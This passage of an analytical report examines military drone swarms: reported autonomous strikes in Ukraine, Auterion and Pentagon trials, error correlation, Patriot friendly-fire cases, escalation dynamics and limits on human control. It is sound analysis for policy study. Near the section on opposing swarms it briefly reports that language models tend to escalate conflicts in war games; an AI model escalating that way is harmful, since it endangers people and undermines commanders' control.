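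Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a more serious claim, that ten Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers at Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024 without a human decision to attack. The drones reportedly cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard software. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made the claim, which became public only in June 2026. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

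If the account is true, the case would be exceptional because the drones chose their own targets. Whether it would be exceptional as a swarm is unclear, since Kokhanovskyy's reported account does not describe how the ten drones worked together, and each could have searched for targets alone. The account may never be proved, because a drone that has cut its link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log.

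Ukraine has made a similar accusation against Russia. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times report, Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The Zaporizhzhia attack involved one drone, so even if the investigators are right, it is evidence about autonomous weapons rather than swarms.

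*What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm* (Butson, 2026) reports that the pilot of an American F-15E shot down over Iran during the 2026 war described a great many drones moving as if they were a single organism. Large drones flew in the centre, and smaller ones hung below like tentacles. The pilot had suffered a concussion while ejecting, and intelligence officials disagree about what he saw. Even a perfect view might not have shown whether the drones were a swarm because, as Veselov points out, drones following synchronised plans can look much like one from outside without communicating.

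### What Auterion has demonstrated

Auterion, an American company that makes software and computers for drones, has twice publicly demonstrated one person attacking with several drones. The first demonstration was on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a military site in Florida. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that a single operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the attack, and the drones then hit three separate targets. According to the company's account in Defense and Munitions, its software navigated, kept the drones in formation, prevented collisions and controlled the final approach.

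The company called this the first "true one-to-many lethal strike" by a commercial provider with small expendable drones. The drones carried warheads designed to pierce heavy armour. The targets were inflatable tanks, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an article by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The test could therefore show that one person can direct three live weapons, but not that the weapons would have stopped a tank.

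Manson watched the other demonstration, on a farm in Maryland, and Bloomberg published her account in August 2026. Five quadcopters took off from a cornfield and formed a V. Their target was a working British tank, built in 1984, which the company had bought online for a little over $100,000. The operator zoomed in on video from the lead drone, picked five points on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres without further input and hit the tank's side one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives. One drone caught fire, and the tank survived.

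A person chose the tank and the five places to hit it, so one button released five strikes on a single target. Each drone locked on to its own patch of the image and would have followed the tank if it had moved. In those last 200 metres the five behaved much like guided missiles launched together. The published account does not describe them exchanging information at that stage, or explain what would have happened to the fifth drone if the first four had already destroyed the tank.

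Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that software helped identify the target in hundreds of them. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces would not comment. These drones attacked singly, so the strikes should not be counted as swarm attacks. Meier's account also seems to conflict with a Small Wars Journal report that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of interception. Both could be accurate if the rule covers choosing a target but not steering towards one that a person has picked.

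Meier says a human commander currently checks every target the software finds before a drone may attack it, although the technology could already operate without that check. He calls whether to remove the check "a political decision".

### The Pentagon's trials

The Florida attack was part of the launch of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous drone swarms, with 27 selected participants. Its results are more informative than those of a company's own demonstration because an official discussed the failures with Bloomberg.

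In a trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups that were parked outside the permitted area. An official thought their software had fallen back on earlier training, when it had learned to recognise white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. Human commanders rejected the proposals. The software had made two separate errors. It misidentified the pickups, and it failed to rule them out because of their location, which a simple check against the map would have done.

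The official described people in these trials as "on the loop", but added that a commander confirms the choice of target. If the drones had to wait for that confirmation before attacking the pickups, people were "in the loop" instead.

By August the Pentagon had found no company that could do everything it wanted, and it was counting on several to combine their work. An employee of one participating company said that radio links were hard to set up properly, and an official said it was hard to fit enough computing power on a combat drone. A further round, due in September, was to include launching several drones from one launcher. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir were among the companies due to take part. Auterion has controlled two swarms of 11 drones at once in its own experiments.

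### One Swedish drone that picked its target

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026) identifies the aircraft as BAE Systems' ALMA, with onboard software from Scaleout. People set the mission and its limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene. Amir (2026) notes in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the limits included a map drawn by a person.

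This was a single drone, separate from the Swedish quadcopter swarm that Gosselin-Malo described. It had more freedom to choose its target than any of the groups in Auterion's demonstrations, which shows that drones' authority to attack need not depend on how many fly together. An army could let software choose targets for one drone, or require a person to choose every target for 100.

The result also leaves a lot untested. The published account does not mention civilian vehicles on the range, and the software's limits already specified that anything worth attacking would be inside the marked area. BAE's announcement of the three-day event described about 20 start-ups and technology companies but left out the strike. Weapons could also choose their own targets before this. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can detect and attack radar transmitters by itself. But the Harpy finds a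 radar by its signal, whereas the Swedish drone had to recognise a vehicle by its appearance and compare it with others.

### Systems that exist mainly as announcements

The largest reported swarms have the weakest evidence behind them. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported in January 2026 that one soldier had supervised more than 200 drones in a military test. In December 2025, state media covered the first flight of the Jiu Tian, a large unmanned aircraft that they say can release swarms of smaller drones. These claims have no independent confirmation, and they leave open who would choose the targets. Tollast warns that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan are sometimes based on pre-programmed light shows. China may well have better swarms than its light shows suggest, but footage of many drones in the air can't establish that they are coordinating.

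Companies elsewhere also advertise capabilities they have not yet tested. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, but when The Wall Street Journal published its report, the company was still preparing to test 100 and Ukrainian units were flying three. *SIRBAI unveils AI-driven drone swarm technology at UMEX 2026* (Singsit, 2026) covers the launch of another system at an arms fair in January. A launch shows that a product is for sale, but a buyer would still need to know how many drones have flown together, what they did when the radio links failed, and whether anyone outside the company observed the flights.

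## How could a swarm save lives or take them by mistake?

A swarm can save lives most directly by doing work that would otherwise put soldiers in the line of fire, such as breaching, in which attackers have to open a lane through wire and mines while defenders shoot at them. Clyne (2026) reports in *Soldiers test drone-delivered breach capability* that US Army doctrine allows for 50% casualties in a deliberate breach. That figure is a planning assumption rather than a measured rate, so it can't show how many lives a robot saves.

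### The Fort Bragg trials

From 17 to 28 August 2026, the US Army's 20th Engineer Brigade tested unmanned breaching at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in Project Sandhills 2.0. The Army's own account, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), describes soldiers planning a route on a computer and sending self-driving trucks along it to clear an obstacle. The trucks carried line charges, long tubes of explosive that blast a path.

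Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes a Ford F-250 pickup moving one of these charges into place. Another F-250 carried a shotgun turret that destroyed two flying targets. According to Allums, a person had to authorise the turret's shots. A small shipping container launched drones one after another, and software searched aerial pictures for hidden mines.

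The trials showed that machines could carry out the steps of a breach on a range. Allums says the machines could reduce the risk to soldiers, but gives no casualty estimate and doesn't mention anyone playing a defender who fights back. The Army lists drone swarms among the equipment, though neither account describes drones dividing up work among themselves. In July the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire. The prototypes may face a harder test soon, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that an assessment is due in early 2027.

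Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes an exercise against a mock enemy at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division held back its infantry while drones flew in waves of five, some to attack bunkers and others to drop smoke. Two ground robots then took explosive charges up to the wire, which kept people away from it. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, judged the breach a success, but said the ground robots needed to cope better with rough terrain. The drones were not yet a swarm, because each had its own operator. When the brigade gave one soldier three drones in a separate exercise, Bell said it "didn't work that well".

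### What the casualty evidence shows

Ukraine has far more experience of sending robots in place of people. Its ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). In one brigade, about 19 in 20 tasks were supply or evacuation. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him failed, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission.

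These cases are good evidence that robots can save individual soldiers, but they involve single robots rather than swarms, and the number of missions alone doesn't show how many lives were saved. If soldiers making the same trips would have suffered one casualty per 1,000 trips, 100,000 robot missions would have prevented about 100 casualties. At one casualty per 100 trips, they would have prevented about 1,000. Bidochko gives no such rate, and some of the trips might never have happened without robots.

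Robots can also save attackers' lives even when an assault fails. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the assault. No Ukrainian infantry took part, so Ukraine lost only machines.

A more serious objection is that armies will use the same technology to make the battlefield deadlier. *Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) notes that American commanders hope to clear a path for armoured units with massed drone strikes. Armies in the First World War tried something similar with artillery, and Dougherty argues that it made their situation worse. Sending a robot to the wire protects the engineer it replaces, but the infantry who follow still have to cross ground that enemy drones are watching.

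Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in Ukraine from January to June 2026, up from 218 in the same months of 2025, according to United Nations figures in The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). UN News (2026) reports 1,272 civilian deaths in total in the six months to the end of May, with long-range missiles and drones the leading cause. The figures don't separate swarms from other drones, so they can't show whether coordination makes attacks more or less dangerous to civilians.

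### Can better surveillance prevent wrong strikes?

Many mistaken strikes begin when someone misreads what they see. Larry Lewis (2018) of CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight.

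A sensing swarm might have prevented some of these deaths by watching the field from several sides, for long enough to show that the same people cut grass there every morning. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan put more effort into this "pattern of life" surveillance and considered the risks to civilians earlier in their planning. Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. This is the best evidence that surveillance can save civilians, although the forces also changed their planning and the improvement did not depend on swarms.

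More video helps less if people have already made up their minds about a target. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses a 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians. In both, operators interpreted ambiguous information as evidence that the target was legitimate. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and identified 12 ways it happens. AI is better suited to a specific problem on that list, such as noticing that someone has entered a building, than to preventing civilian harm in general.

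Surveillance also can't protect civilians from an operator who means to hit them. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* covers a UN bulletin on attacks in which drone operators deliberately targeted people driving, cycling or walking outdoors. The operators could see their targets on camera. The rest of this section is about unintended deaths.

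### When most alarms are wrong

Rare targets make false alarms common, as in the earlier example of the camp. Suppose a swarm observes 100 people, two of whom are hostile. Its classifier flags 95% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it will flag 1.9 hostile people and 4.9 harmless ones, so only about 28% of its alarms are right. If p is the hostile share of the population, s the share of hostile people it flags, and f the share of harmless people it flags, then

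share of alarms that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f] = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28%.

An operator who hears that the classifier is "95% accurate" may expect 95% of alarms to be right. If two people in 100 are hostile, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 of the others, instead of one in 20, to meet that expectation.

A mixed swarm can raise the share of correct alarms by checking each one with a different kind of sensor. If the second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 88% of the people flagged by both will be hostile, but the pair will catch only 90% of hostile people. If both sensors are cameras running the same software, they may both mistake a rake for a rifle in poor light, and the share of correct alarms could stay at 28%. Two more drones of the same model may therefore add very little, because the benefit comes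 from having a different kind of evidence.

### How one error becomes many

One drone's mistake can spread to the whole swarm through their shared picture of the scene. If a drone labels a bus as a missile launcher and sends only the label, the others receive nothing to indicate that it is wrong. They may also count the same report more than once, as in the earlier example. Sending the image, the time and the confidence along with the label would let a drone with a better view correct it.

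Wrong labels can mislead people too. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. Crootof notes that the crew had contradictory data, including the aircraft's size, but shot the airliner down and killed 290 civilians. Crootof also thinks insufficient or inappropriate data probably led to what appears to have been an American strike on an Iranian school in March 2026, which killed at least 175 people. When Crootof wrote in April, nobody had established whether AI played a part in the strike.

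Copying the same software to every drone creates a different risk. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1% chance of making a dangerous error on a mission. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the errors come from one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that no drone errs and a 1% chance that all 100 err together.

| | Independent errors | One fully shared flaw |
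|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that at least two of three drones are wrong | 0.03% | 1% |

The average is the same in both cases, so an average error rate doesn't show how bad the worst mission could be. As the last row shows, a vote among identical drones works very well against independent errors but not at all against an error they all share, so their agreement gives false comfort. Real swarms fall between these extremes, because dirt on a lens affects one drone while a gap in the training data affects all of them. In the Pentagon's June 2026 trial, drones proposed attacking white pickups, which looks like a shared error because an official traced the mistake to earlier training.

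### The Patriot shootings

The best-documented case of supervised automation killing friendly crews comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot can identify incoming missiles and fire at them largely automatically. Its crews supervised software that identified targets faster than people could check them, and the operator of an armed swarm might have to do the same.

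The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shooting in detail. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's automatic identification system had also failed, probably without warning the crew.

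Several things could still have saved the Tornado. The battery could have used a simpler identification code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed connection to headquarters and a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

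After that shooting, commanders added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that crews kept their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher could fire as soon as it was made ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

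Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of the human errors involved, thought the officer did not deserve a reprimand. The safeguard depended on the officer remembering, at the most stressful moment of the engagement, which mode the batteries were in. A swarm's operator could make the same mistake with an order such as "resume" if some drones would go back to searching and others to an attack.

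With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even rare errors were dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two wrongful shootings amount to about one per 20,000 flights. However, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, but an army that looked only at the rate per flight would have badly underestimated the problem.

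The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification and better data-sharing. The recommendation on data-sharing complicates the case against shared pictures, because the Tornado's attackers knew too little of what other units knew. Sharing helps when it adds separate evidence, such as a flight plan or another radar's track, but does harm when it only passes on a conclusion.

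People also shoot at their own side without this kind of automation. The Defense Science Board describes an American aircraft that attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters in March 2026, and that all six crew members had survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter. Software therefore has to be compared with fallible people, but its particular danger is that it can repeat a mistake in every battery or drone that runs it.

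### Old orders, tricks and falling machines

An order to attack can become wrong while a drone is out of contact. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on vehicles at a crossroads until 06:00, and friendly troops capture it at 05:40. Any drone that has lost its link could attack those troops in the next 20 minutes. Permission to attack should therefore expire much sooner than permission to watch, even if this lets a jammer stop the attack.

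An enemy can also exploit what the software has learned. Crootof recounts a DARPA test in which eight US Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. Such misses mainly endanger the side relying on the system, but if developers respond by making the classifier more sensitive, it will probably flag more civilians. An enemy might also make a civilian vehicle look like a military one so that the swarm attacks it and the swarm's owner takes the blame.

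Unarmed vehicles can also kill people. A self-driving pickup truck can hit someone, and a drone can fall on them. Some of the quadcopters at Fort Campbell fell in high wind, and the risk from a fall grows with a drone's weight. The Mule 28, which dropped an explosive charge in the Oregon National Guard's breaching test, weighs about 20 kg empty and can lift another 90 kg. If an empty one hit the ground at 20 metres per second, it would strike with the energy of a 20 kg sack dropped from a seven-storey building.

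A larger swarm increases this risk even if each drone is reliable. If one drone in 1,000 fails in each hour of flight, an operator can expect a failure every 100 hours with ten drones and every ten hours with 100. Position errors can also cause collisions. If interference shifts every drone's estimated position by the same amount, the swarm may keep its spacing but fly into a hill. If the shifts differ, the drones may fly into each other.

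### When two swarms meet

Two swarms that behave sensibly alone could escalate a confrontation that neither side wants, even if no commander orders it and no software malfunctions. For example, each side of a border might keep 10% more drones in the air than it counts on the other side. If one side has ten up, the other launches 11, the first goes to about 12, and so on. If each reaction takes ten seconds, the two sides will have about 190 drones in the air between them after four minutes.

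If one side flies *a* drones for each one it detects and the other flies *b*, the numbers grow whenever *a* × *b* is more than 1. Even a side that flies only 0.8 drones for each one it detects can end up adding more and more if its rival flies 1.3, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Neither side can find this problem by testing its own swarm alone, because the result depends on the other side's rule, which is probably secret. A fixed limit on how many drones can launch without new approval would stop the growth, but a commander who feared a real attack might be reluctant to set one.

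This example is simplified and hypothetical. Little public evidence shows how opposing swarms would behave. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) mentions live flights at the Naval Postgraduate School with 50 drones on each side, but not what they revealed about escalation. Crootof warns that language models tend to escalate conflicts in war games. That could matter if armies let such models direct a swarm's response, though choosing a strategy in a game is very different from controlling drones at a border.

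### Are large armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn argues that one kind of swarm already belongs in this category. He means swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, so that they move and choose targets without a person. He compares them with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in three ways:

- **Harm:** A swarm can in principle be large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties. His example is 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles.
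- **Morality:** Existing software can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, so a fully autonomous swarm would be indiscriminate.
- **Method:** Swarms kill with ordinary bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation. Kallenborn accepts that they fail this comparison.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who made the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about tiny killer drones, says autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction automatically, "because you can launch as many as you want". Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many people who are willing to shoot, but a few people could do it with autonomous weapons.

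Treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from orbit, and Kallenborn points out that those bans would cover such swarms if they were classified as weapons of mass destruction. But he cites research by Seth Carus showing that the US government alone has used 20 definitions of the term. Carus treats a United Nations definition as authoritative. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect.

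Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) uses the 1977 version of that definition to conclude that swarms "virtually amount to" such weapons. Kallenborn finds the definition too vague, because a poison such as ricin can be used to assassinate one person, and almost any weapon can do comparable harm. Other critics want to drop the term because it groups weapons that need very different defences. An article in War on the Rocks replies that the term is the only framework for asking whether a new weapon deserves the special treatment given to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

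Kallenborn also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and would make a poor strategic deterrent, since an enemy has many ways to defend against them. A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that terrorists would choose drones for mass killing, because a rifle or a truck is simpler to use against a crowd. The commenter thinks drones are better suited to assassinating prominent people. This objection is stronger for small groups than for states, which can buy drones by the thousand.

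The moral argument may also weaken as software improves. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, partly because a robot is expendable and so can hold its fire. Kallenborn replies that this needs technology that does not yet exist, and that armies would still want to protect valuable machines.

The larger problem with Kallenborn's case is that it depends little on coordination between drones. Ten thousand aircraft with large bombs could kill a huge number of people whether or not they exchanged messages, and a single drone with bad software can attack indiscriminately. His argument is therefore about autonomous weapons in large numbers. It is a reasonable warning about what states could build, but it does not describe the swarms of three to eight drones that Ukraine has reportedly used.

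### What testing can show

By the 3/n rule given earlier, 300 independent trials without an error show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. A system with an error rate of p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n trials without an error. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. "95% confidence" here means that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record.

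A 1% bound on the error rate is not good enough for many uses. Ruling out an error as rare as Patriot's one in 20,000 flights would take about 60,000 error-free trials.

Swarms make it easy to overcount trials. Three flights of 100 drones produce 300 records, but if the drones share software, weather and targets, a shared flaw had only three chances to appear. Three error-free trials are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Three hundred flights over snow are weak evidence of how a swarm will perform over a market town in summer, and testing may have to start again after a software update.

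Finding a fault is useful only if somebody acts on it. Hawley (2007) reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include a warning about it.

The Oregon engineers added risk gradually in their June 2026 breaching test. Their drone first carried a dummy charge, then dummies with detonators, and finally a live charge. Clyne reports that they set off the explosives through a tube that unspooled behind the drone, because an enemy could jam an electronic trigger or activate it early. The engineers now want a drone that finds the wire and drops the charge by itself. The June flights can't show that this would be safe, because the software would also have to recognise wire and notice anyone standing beside it.

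Simulation lets developers test rare combinations of events that no army could stage safely. They can run the same attack thousands of times with a broken communications link, a surrendering soldier and a sudden gust. But a simulation can reveal only problems that its model can produce. Real vehicles blocked each other at Fort Campbell, for example, which never happened in the simulation.

*Formal verification* goes further by proving that a model of the system can never break a stated rule. Suppose two quadcopters fly straight at each other at 15 metres per second. Each takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 5 metres per second every second. Each then needs

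15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 25.5 metres

to stop. If both always start to react while they are more than 51 metres apart, they can't collide. The proof covers every possible approach of this kind, which no number of test flights could do. It also depends on its assumptions. If a tailwind cuts each drone's braking to 4 metres per second every second, they need about 62 metres and the guarantee no longer holds.

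The planner by Chen and colleagues (2026) and the forecasts by Abioye and colleagues (2025), both described earlier, use formal methods successfully, but neither involves weapons. Nobody can yet prove in the same way that a camera will recognise a surrendering soldier, because there is no exact mathematical description of what such a soldier looks like.

*Run-time limits* are meant to contain the errors that get through. A small, separate program can block any attack outside a marked area, after a set time, or beyond a set number of strikes. In the earlier example of a fully shared flaw, a cap of three attacks before a new review would reduce the worst case from 100 wrong attacks to three, if the reviewer noticed the problem. The list of approved actions in Majeed and Majid's 2026 system is a simpler limit of this kind.

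A map check could have ruled out the pickups in the Pentagon's trial, but it needs an independent source of information. If the check relies on the same satellite signal as the drone, and an enemy has falsified that signal, it may approve an attack after the drone has left the permitted area.

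## Can a person control each use of force by a swarm?

Map checks and strike caps limit what a swarm can attack, but many people also want a human to decide on each attack. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) explains that the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" for this demand. Article 36 (2014) urged states to explicitly require such control by law. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think this control should help hold people accountable and ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes decisions that affect people's lives.

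Whether a person can control each use of force by a swarm depends largely on what counts as one attack. Nobody can steer every vehicle in a large swarm, but a person can control force without doing so. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, an operator chooses the target and authorises the whole swarm, which then works out which members should carry out the attack. The number of decisions a person must make therefore matters more than the number of drones. A hundred drones sent against one bridge need one decision about the target, while a single drone that picks its own targets over a town might need dozens.

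### Four forms of control

A person can approve each target, approve several together, set limits in advance, or watch the swarm and stop it if necessary.

| Form of control | What the person must know | Time needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each target | What the target is now and who is near it | Seconds to minutes per target | Requests pile up, or the person approves them without checking |
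| Approving a group of targets | That everything in the group is a lawful target | Less per target, unless each needs its own check | One wrong target gets approval along with the rest |
| Setting limits in advance | What could enter the area and how well the software works there | Planning time, but none during the attack | The situation changes, or the software misidentifies something |
| Watching with power to stop | What the swarm is about to do | Constant attention, plus time for the order to arrive | The person reacts too late, or the order never arrives |

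*Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not legally protected, so recognising a soldier is not enough to approve a target. The law protects people who are defenceless because they are wounded, sick, unconscious or shipwrecked, and those who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A soldier might surrender just after a drone photographs them, so each approval should expire quickly.

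Group approval works best when the targets share something that a person can check, such as being parked inside a military depot. It is riskier for 12 trucks on a public road. If software labels each truck correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 12 labels are right is only 54%.

A commander can limit the area, the time, the type of target and the number of strikes. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests that such decisions should take into account how the system works, the user's training, the target, the surroundings and the law. The Swedish drone that chose its own target worked within such limits.

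Limits can also leave too much to software. In a 2021 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Maaike Verbruggen describes a December 2020 test of the US military's Golden Horde programme in which two weapons bombed the wrong target. The weapons used a playbook, a set of programmed behaviours that the software chose between depending on the surroundings.

An operator watching the swarm has little time to correct a mistake. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers the last 200 metres to its target in about 13 seconds. If the operator takes ten seconds to notice a problem and the stop order takes another four to reach the drone, the drone will already have reached its target.

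### A time budget for approvals

Suppose 30 armed drones each find a possible target at the same time and send the same person a request for approval. At 20 seconds per request, reviewing them all takes ten minutes. But each request is valid for only 60 seconds, because the target may move or someone may walk up to it, so the person can review only three before the rest expire.

The swarm's default determines what happens to the other 27. If the drones need a person's approval before they attack, the requests expire and the army loses 27 opportunities. If they attack unless a person says no, they carry out 27 attacks that nobody has reviewed. The workload is the same either way, but the person controls every attack when approval is required and only a tenth of the possible attacks when it isn't.

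With *r* reviewers, requests valid for *V* seconds and reviews that take *t* seconds each, the number of simultaneous requests that people can review is

*r* × ⌊*V*/*t*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Changing the swarm or its mission changes the result:

| Arrangement | Requests | Reviewed in time |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all requests together | 30 | 3 |
| Fewer weapons: six armed drones, one request each | 6 | 3 |
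| Slower tempo: one request every 20 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| Two reviewers | 30 | 6 |
| Ten reviewers | 30 | 30 |
| Tighter limits that rule out 24 targets | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed targets, valid for ten minutes | 30 | 30 |

Two changes can work well together. With six requests, two reviewers would be able to review every target in time. Tighter limits are also safer with human approval, because a person may still catch a wrong target that the software fails to reject.

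Ten reviewers would use up much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive. They would also have to coordinate, because two of them could separately approve attacks on either side of the same house without considering the combined danger to the family inside.

Slow communications leave even less time for review. If a request takes ten seconds to arrive and the answer takes another ten, the person has 40 seconds left and can review only two targets. In Ukraine, operators of Swarmer's software can reportedly transmit to their drones only once a minute, so a target might no longer be valid by the time they can send an approval.

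If more requests arrive than people can review, something also has to rank them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that a targeting specialist who proposes some targets and disregards others limits the commander's choice. Software that ranks 30 requests would do the same, because the person reviewing them would probably never see most of them.

A reviewer can decide in time and still be wrong. In the casualty-search experiment described earlier, people misclassified 13% of pictures even when they could ask for sharper ones. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, who told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and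 intervene before it caused harm. An army could test its reviewers by adding known wrong targets to an exercise and counting how many they reject.

### Verbruggen's case

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, argues that operators have much less influence over a swarm than over a single machine. An operator cannot program or command the swarm itself, because only its members physically exist. The swarm's behaviour results from how its members react to orders, each other and their surroundings. Operators struggle to form an accurate picture of the swarm, so they cannot easily predict what an order will do. Slow communication links and badly timed orders make this worse. She concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or quick decisions, which would rule out many military uses.

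Verbruggen expects playbooks to be the most common way to control swarms in battle, but she objects that they reflect their designers' intentions instead of the operator's. She similarly contrasts two American air-defence systems. Commanders of the Navy's Aegis write rules for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Patriot's operators choose from ready-made modes on a display. The Patriot shootings support her concern, because Patriot misclassified the British Tornado using criteria that were not tailored to the war in Iraq.

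She also asks whether it is fair to blame operators for a weapon they struggle to control, but she insists that people must remain fully accountable. This is a good reason to give operators the power to refuse a mission they can't supervise properly.

However, much of Verbruggen's evidence concerns how swarms move, and a swarm can move unpredictably without attacking unpredictably. A designer can let drones choose their own paths but require a person's approval before any of them releases a weapon. Verbruggen accepts that not every problem applies to every swarm, and that the concerns are most pressing for decentralised swarms, especially those with emergent behaviour.

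In 2019 Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away, but Ukraine's first reported use came in 2024. The small swarms reported there avoid some of the problems described above, because an operator has far less to keep track of with three drones and one chosen trench than with 100 drones. But if the operator approves an area before the drones have found anything in it, much of Verbruggen's objection applies again.

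### Is control impossible at swarm scale?

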